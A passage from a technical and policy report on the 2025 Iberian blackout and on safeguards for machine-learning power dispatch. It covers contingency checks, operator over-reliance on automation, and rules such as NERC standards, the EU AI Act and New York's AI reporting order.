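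Underfrequency load shedding then operated as designed but did not help. It responds to a shortage of generation, and by the time frequency had fallen far enough to trigger it, high voltage had already caused the plants to disconnect. Cutting off customers can also raise the voltage further, because it reduces the load on the lines. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the conclusion from the panel's simulations that Spain would have lost synchronism with Europe even with far more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide. A lack of inertia was a popular explanation for the blackout.

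The high voltage before the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was too brief to count as a voltage violation under Europe's incident classification system. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, puts the time above 110% of nominal voltage at 16 seconds, while the system counts only periods longer than 30 seconds. Engineers use these thresholds for reporting, not for control, but a risk model built on such reports would have had no record of the voltage rise that led to the blackout.

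There had been other kinds of warning. A speaker at a hearing of the Congress of Deputies, Spain's lower house, said that disconnections of generators and consumers had increased 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. High voltage had also tripped equipment on 22 April, six days before the blackout.

### Responsibility and later findings

The final report assigns no legal responsibility, and the parties disagree about who is responsible. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, accuses the Spanish regulator, CNMC, of failing to update a voltage-control procedure dating from 2000 (Cándido, *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*). The regulator replies that there were already enough ways to control voltage. By May 2026 it had opened 66 proceedings against companies in the sector. It says these concern possible rule breaches and do not in themselves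 attribute the blackout to the companies (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*).

The first proposed fines, in December 2026, were for minor infringements and were capped at €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). Three separate cases are classed as very serious. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) says the companies involved include Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

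A later report by the regulator examined how power was restored. The power stations that can start without outside electricity had passed their individual tests, but nobody had ever tested the full restoration sequence, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. During the restoration, several attempts to rebuild the grid from these stations failed, and the regions where this happened had to wait for power from their neighbours.

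### Is a learned dispatch model comparable?

The long use of automatic controls is a weak argument for letting a learned model dispatch generators without approval, because relays have to act much faster than dispatch does. A short circuit can destroy equipment or throw generators out of step in less than a second, so operators have no alternative to letting a relay act before any person or large calculation could review its decision. Five-minute dispatch leaves time to check the model's decision with a power flow and contingency analysis.

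AGC is a closer match because it continually adjusts many generators, but it only makes small corrections around a dispatch that another program has already tested against the network's limits. An operator could give a learned model the same role. In the three-bus network, the model might adjust generator 1 between 170 and 180 MW around a conventional secure dispatch. This would save at most $200 an hour when demand is 300 MW, so such a narrow role gives up much of the possible benefit.

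An underfrequency relay is also easier to test than a learned model because it has essentially one input. A technician can feed it a falling frequency, confirm that it trips at the right value within the right time, and know how it will behave in nearly any situation. A learned model for the 118-bus test network has 99 loads as inputs, so no bench test can cover it in the same way. An engineer who changes a relay setting knows which number changed, but retraining a model can change its response to every input at once.

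This advantage applies to each device but not to the grid as a whole. Twenty relays, each either tripped or not, have more than a million possible combinations. In 2011 every important scheme was simple enough to understand in isolation, yet the organisations involved did not foresee what the schemes would do together. Adding a learned model to such a grid creates more combinations to study, even if engineers have tested the model thoroughly by itself.

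Fixed logic can also become wrong when the grid changes. A fixed power factor probably caused fewer problems when Spain had much less solar power. A neural network can become outdated in a similar way, because its weights reflect the old topology until someone retrains it. The ability to retrain is an advantage, provided that engineers repeat the tests afterwards.

The load-shedding relays may have failed in 2025 because they responded only to frequency. A model with voltage among its inputs might have acted sooner, but it would have needed suitable training data. The panel described the blackout as unprecedented, so operating records contained no example. Simulations could have supplied one only if they included the actual trip settings of the power stations and rooftop systems, many of which differed from the rules or were unknown to the operators. A model trained using DC-OPF would not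 have represented voltage.

One lesson from the inquiries for learned dispatch is that contingency analysis should include the automatic actions a failure would trigger, using the settings actually in the field. Otherwise a check may treat a transformer as available when its relay would already have disconnected it. Ramp limits also matter for voltage. ENTSO-E found that some plants without them changed output so fast that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on or off. A learned model that issued new dispatches more often could cause more of these sudden changes, even if every dispatch was feasible.

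The panel also recommends investigating every unexpected generator trip, even on ordinary days, to find bad settings before they contribute to a blackout. Operators could also investigate every dispatch that a check rejects. Ten rejections with the same cause would point to a flaw in the model or the network data, even if the fallback had prevented any harm.

Machine learning already has a narrow role in grid protection. After a fault on one wire of a line, a relay can disconnect that wire briefly and then reconnect it, but reconnection fails if an arc is still burning. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning*, a report by Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues (2023) for a committee of relay engineers, lists among existing applications a neural network whose only task is to detect whether the arc on one line has gone out. The report's acceptance criteria for wider use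 include gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and a backup in case the model fails.

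## Operators and rules as further checks

Five-minute dispatch leaves time for a person to approve each run, unlike a relay, which has to act before anyone can review its decision. Stewart and colleagues recommend matching human oversight to the possible harm. They would let software that writes outage messages to customers run by itself, but would have a person supervise software that controls a transmission breaker. By that standard, dispatch needs supervision too. But an operator who approves every dispatch has very little time for each one and will rarely see a bad one.

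### Approval every five minutes

A 12-hour shift contains 144 dispatches, one every five minutes. The 300-bus test network has 69 generators, so an operator who did nothing else would have about four seconds to consider each generator's output.

If 0.1% of dispatches are bad, one comes up about every seven shifts. The automatic check in the earlier example, which shares 10% of its faults with the model, would still let through about 11.5 bad dispatches a year to the operator, or one every 64 shifts.

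About 10.5 of those 11.5 come from shared faults, such as a wrong breaker position in the network record. An operator whose screens use the same record is unlikely to notice them. If that operator catches half of the others, approval prevents one bad dispatch every two years. An operator with separate information, such as a phone call from a substation, might catch 30% of the shared faults, which would prevent about three bad dispatches a year. These rates are assumptions, like those for the solver.

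The software also needs a rule for when the operator does not answer in time. If it treats silence as approval, dispatches take effect unreviewed in the busiest hours, when the grid is most likely to be in trouble. If it instead keeps the last dispatch in place, one missed approval could use up that dispatch's whole safety margin, as in the earlier example.

Waiting for approval can also make a control loop less stable. If it increases the delay from one step to two, the highest stable gain falls from 1 to about 0.62.

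### Over-reliance on automated advice

No published experiment appears to have measured how often grid operators accept bad dispatches from a learned model. The closest evidence comes from flight simulators and laboratory tasks.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. This is discouraging for dispatch, because a good model is reliable for long periods and operators have many other duties.

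In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick distinguished errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem that the software did not mention, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. In a simulated flight task, students without an automated aid responded to about 97% of events, while students with one responded to about 59% of the events that it failed to report. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges contradicted the aid.

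Training does not remove the problem. Professional pilots in a related simulator study from 1998 also missed many automation failures, and they shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. The percentages for pilots and students may not carry over to grid operators. But FirstEnergy's operator made this kind of omission in the 2003 blackout, dismissing a neighbour's report of a tripped line because no alarm had appeared.

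Explanations of an AI's advice can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Showing the model's confidence worked better in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in which people predicted others' incomes. They trusted the model more when it was likely to be right, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall.

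Stewart and colleagues recommend both remedies for control rooms. One of their examples is a message that the AI changed a voltage regulator's setting because the voltage at a certain point exceeded a threshold. Such a message is useful if the measured voltage is correct. In the three-bus network, if the model's data wrongly show line 1–2 as closed, its explanation for raising generator 1's output could be that line 1–3 has spare capacity. That explanation would be clear and match the screen, but it would be wrong. A confidence figure has the same weakness, because an accurate model can give a high figure for the wrong network.

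In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), asking people to commit to their own answer before seeing the software's advice reduced over-reliance, although participants liked this design less. Grid operators can't work out a full dispatch by hand, but they could predict which large generators should raise or lower their output before seeing the software's recommendation.

A utility could also measure over-reliance directly by showing each operator one deliberately bad dispatch per shift and blocking it from reaching the generators. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The test dispatches would raise the share of bad dispatches each operator sees from 0.1% to about 0.8%, which might also keep operators attentive.

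### What a person can judge

An operator cannot do contingency analysis by eye, because checking 2,200 contingencies in five minutes would leave about a seventh of a second for each. Nor can the operator spot the danger from present flows, since the insecure 240/60 MW dispatch overloads nothing until a line fails.

People are better at questions that the network model does not cover. Suppose demand is steady at 300 MW and a new dispatch moves generator 1 from 180 to 240 MW. Without checking the arithmetic, an operator can ask why so much power should move when nothing seems to have changed. The operator may also know that a crew is working on line 1–2, that a storm is near it, or that the plant's staff reported a problem an hour ago.

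It therefore makes more sense for a program to test every dispatch and send only the unusual ones to a person. If it referred 1% of them, the operator would see about three a day and could spend several minutes on each while the last accepted dispatch stayed in force. The screen should show what changed since the last dispatch, the result of the contingency analysis, the age of each breaker signal and any disagreement between the recorded network and the meters. The other 99% would get no human review, so this arrangement can work only as well as the program's rules for choosing which dispatches to refer.

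The argument for automated advice is that operators are already overloaded. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation. It named data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems the technology might help with. ERCOT expects such tools to help operators decide faster in critical moments, but operators also have the least time to question a recommendation in those moments.

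Stewart and colleagues also warn that operators can lose skills they no longer use. An operator who has not managed an overloaded corridor in two years will be slower to take over when the model fails. They recommend that staff keep training in ordinary grid operation alongside the new tools. A utility that relies on its operators as the fallback would have to test their ability to take over in drills with the AI switched off.

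### What the rules demand

Few rules refer to learned dispatch, and even fewer require a check on each dispatch. The table compares the main rules, of which only the North American standards, the EU AI Act and the New York order create legal duties.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Independent check | Fallback | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American reliability standards | Yes | A security assessment at least every 30 minutes | A backup for a lost control centre | Evidence that assessments ran |
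| NERC's 2024 white paper | No | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Human oversight, but no second solver | Must be robust, which may include backups | Automatic logs |
| US and allied guidance on operational technology | No | Recommends oversight and testing | Recommends fail-safes | Recommends monitoring |
| New York order | Yes | None | None | A report on AI systems every six months |
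| Stewart and colleagues | No | Recommend a rule-based check | Recommend an off-switch and backups | Recommend a file of tests and known limits |

### North American reliability standards

NERC's reliability standards become enforceable in the United States once FERC approves them. Two of them, TOP-001 and IRO-008, require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes. The assessment must cover present conditions and those that would follow a failure. Its inputs include load, generation, outages, equipment ratings and the known status of protection systems.

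This is close to the contingency analysis that a learned dispatch needs, but it isn't required at the right time. A program that runs every five minutes can issue six dispatches between two required assessments. Many operators run the analysis more often than the minimum, but these requirements don't oblige them to test a proposed dispatch before it reaches the generators.

Another standard, TOP-010, requires operators to have a procedure for judging whether their real-time data is good enough, showing its quality to control-room staff and dealing with problems. They also need a monitor that warns them when the alarm software has failed. FirstEnergy had no such warning in 2003. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for the network record or require a source of topology data that the dispatch program does not use. A company could follow its procedure correctly and still have line 1–2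 wrongly recorded as closed.

The standards also require certified operators in the control room, but do not require them to approve individual dispatches. The standards apply regardless of the software in use, so a utility that adopted a learned model would have the same duties as before.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advice, not a standard. NERC does not appear to have followed it with a mandatory standard specifically for AI, and FERC does not appear to have ordered one. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues still listed the lack of a standard way to test AI for the grid as a risk. They also found it unclear who would be liable if an AI-enabled device caused an incident: its manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator. They cite a NERC report for the warning that people tend to assume AI reasons as they do, and so can misjudge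 when it will fail.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most detailed binding law on the subject, but it may not cover a learned dispatch model. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026 but are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

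A high-risk system must have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and automatic logs. It must be accurate and robust, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. People must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to over-rely on its output. Organisations using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

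Whether any of this applies to dispatch depends on the Act's two definitions of a safety component. The first is broad enough to include a component whose failure endangers people or property, which a bad dispatch could do. The second, in the introductory text, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A grid cannot function without dispatch. Under the second definition, a learned program that watches for overloads would therefore be high-risk and face stricter rules than the learned program that chose the dispatch, which would not be high-risk.

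The definition of AI is also uncertain. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that exclude some systems used to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and that mention linear regression. A learned dispatch model approximates such a method, and in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, linear regression ranked first for DC-OPF. A large neural network trained for the same task would be harder to exclude, but it could break the same line limit.

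A further exemption covers systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task. A model that suggests a starting point to a conventional solver could plausibly qualify, which seems reasonable because the solver still computes the answer. The case for exempting a model whose dispatch takes effect after a quick approval would be much weaker.

Europe also has rules that apply however AI is defined. A 2017 EU regulation on operating transmission systems requires operators to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. That is twice as often as the North American minimum, but it still allows three five-minute dispatches between runs.

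### Guidance on operational technology

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document covers the hardware and software that control physical equipment, known as operational technology, in power stations, water works and factories as well as grids.

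The agencies advise organisations to decide first whether they need AI for a task, to keep people responsible for safety, and to build in fail-safes. They advise against using language models for safety decisions. They also discuss the loss of operators' skills, a concern that extends beyond dispatch. The guidance gives operators a good list of questions for vendors, but it doesn't set an error rate, a number of contingencies to test or a deadline. Utilities don't have to follow it unless a regulator or a contract requires them to.

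### New York's order and a petition in Connecticut

Regulators cannot enforce much until they know which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI use every six months, with the first report due within 60 days. The commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) quotes a state official who called a failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the order as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities.

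So far the order is closer to an inventory than a safety audit, since it does not require utilities to test a model's decisions or keep a fallback. The uses that WXXI News lists are inspections, outage modelling and customer service, not dispatch. The New York Independent System Operator, rather than the utilities, dispatches the state's main power stations under federally approved market rules, so even complete reports from the utilities may contain little about dispatch.

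WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have similarly petitioned for details of each AI system, including how much human oversight it has. Asking about oversight would be useful in New York too, if utilities had to answer precisely, because "a person approves each action" could describe a careful review or four seconds per generator. The petition creates no duty unless the state's regulator accepts it.

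### The Idaho assessment

Stewart and colleagues provide a way to decide which uses of AI on the grid should have the strictest rules. They considered what would happen if each of 11 uses were attacked in any of ten ways, including false input data, corrupted training data and theft of the model. They judged the consequences by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, danger to life, cost, and whether staff could still understand the system. They then gave each use a colour from green to red.

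The researchers rated the risk of using AI for predictive maintenance green, the lowest level, and for fault location orange. They rated autonomous grid control, in which AI changes protection settings and reacts to events by itself, red. They also ranked the harm from *not* using AI, which was high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous control. On these rankings, autonomous control carries the most risk without offering the largest benefit, which is a reason to start with other uses.

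The rankings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and Stewart and colleagues say that a use ranked moderate in one system may rank high in another. The rankings have no separate entry for five-minute dispatch, and autonomous protection has to act much faster than dispatch does. The ten categories concern deliberate attacks, but an accidental error in the network record could have the same effect as a false input. Such an error calls for different precautions, since encryption does not correct a wrong breaker position from a faulty contact.

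Their practical advice is more directly useful for dispatch. They suggest that a simple rule-based program could catch a recommendation that breaks a constraint before it takes effect, and that such checks could be relaxed as trust grows. Relaxing them is a mistake in dispatch, because a year without a rejected dispatch may mean either that the model is good or that no unusual outage happened. Another reason for caution is that people in the flight experiments monitored automation worst when it had been consistently reliable. If the check takes few resources to run, there is little to gain from removing it.

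### General standards or standards for AI

There is a strong case for a technology-neutral standard, which regulates the dispatch rather than the program that produced it. An overload of 2 MW heats a line equally whether a neural network or a conventional solver caused it, and both kinds of program fail when the topology is wrong. A neutral rule also avoids arguments about whether linear regression is AI, and a company cannot escape it by renaming its product. Regulators do not have to rewrite it for each new kind of model, which matters because Stewart and colleagues expect AI adoption to outpace standards.

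The argument for AI-specific rules is that some problems may not show up in a single dispatch, such as changed behaviour after retraining, inputs outside the training range and growing swings. Under a standard that covers only outputs, a model with one of these problems would enter service, and the problem would be found afterwards, if at all.

Defenders of neutral standards can reply that conventional software changes too, and that a general rule could require tests after every important update. Such a rule would cover much of the gap, but engineers also need to know what to test. For a learned model, this includes the range of its training data and its response to small changes in input, which a general rule would probably leave out unless someone wrote them in.

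The most useful reform would therefore apply mostly the same rules to conventional programs and learned models. It would require every dispatch to pass contingency analysis before it takes effect, and the check to use at least one source of topology data that the dispatch program does not use. Including conventional programs is reasonable given what happened in 2003. For learned models, regulators could also require repeat tests after retraining and a log of the model version, inputs, check result and any human override for every dispatch. Those logs would also provide the failure rates that no operator appears to have published.
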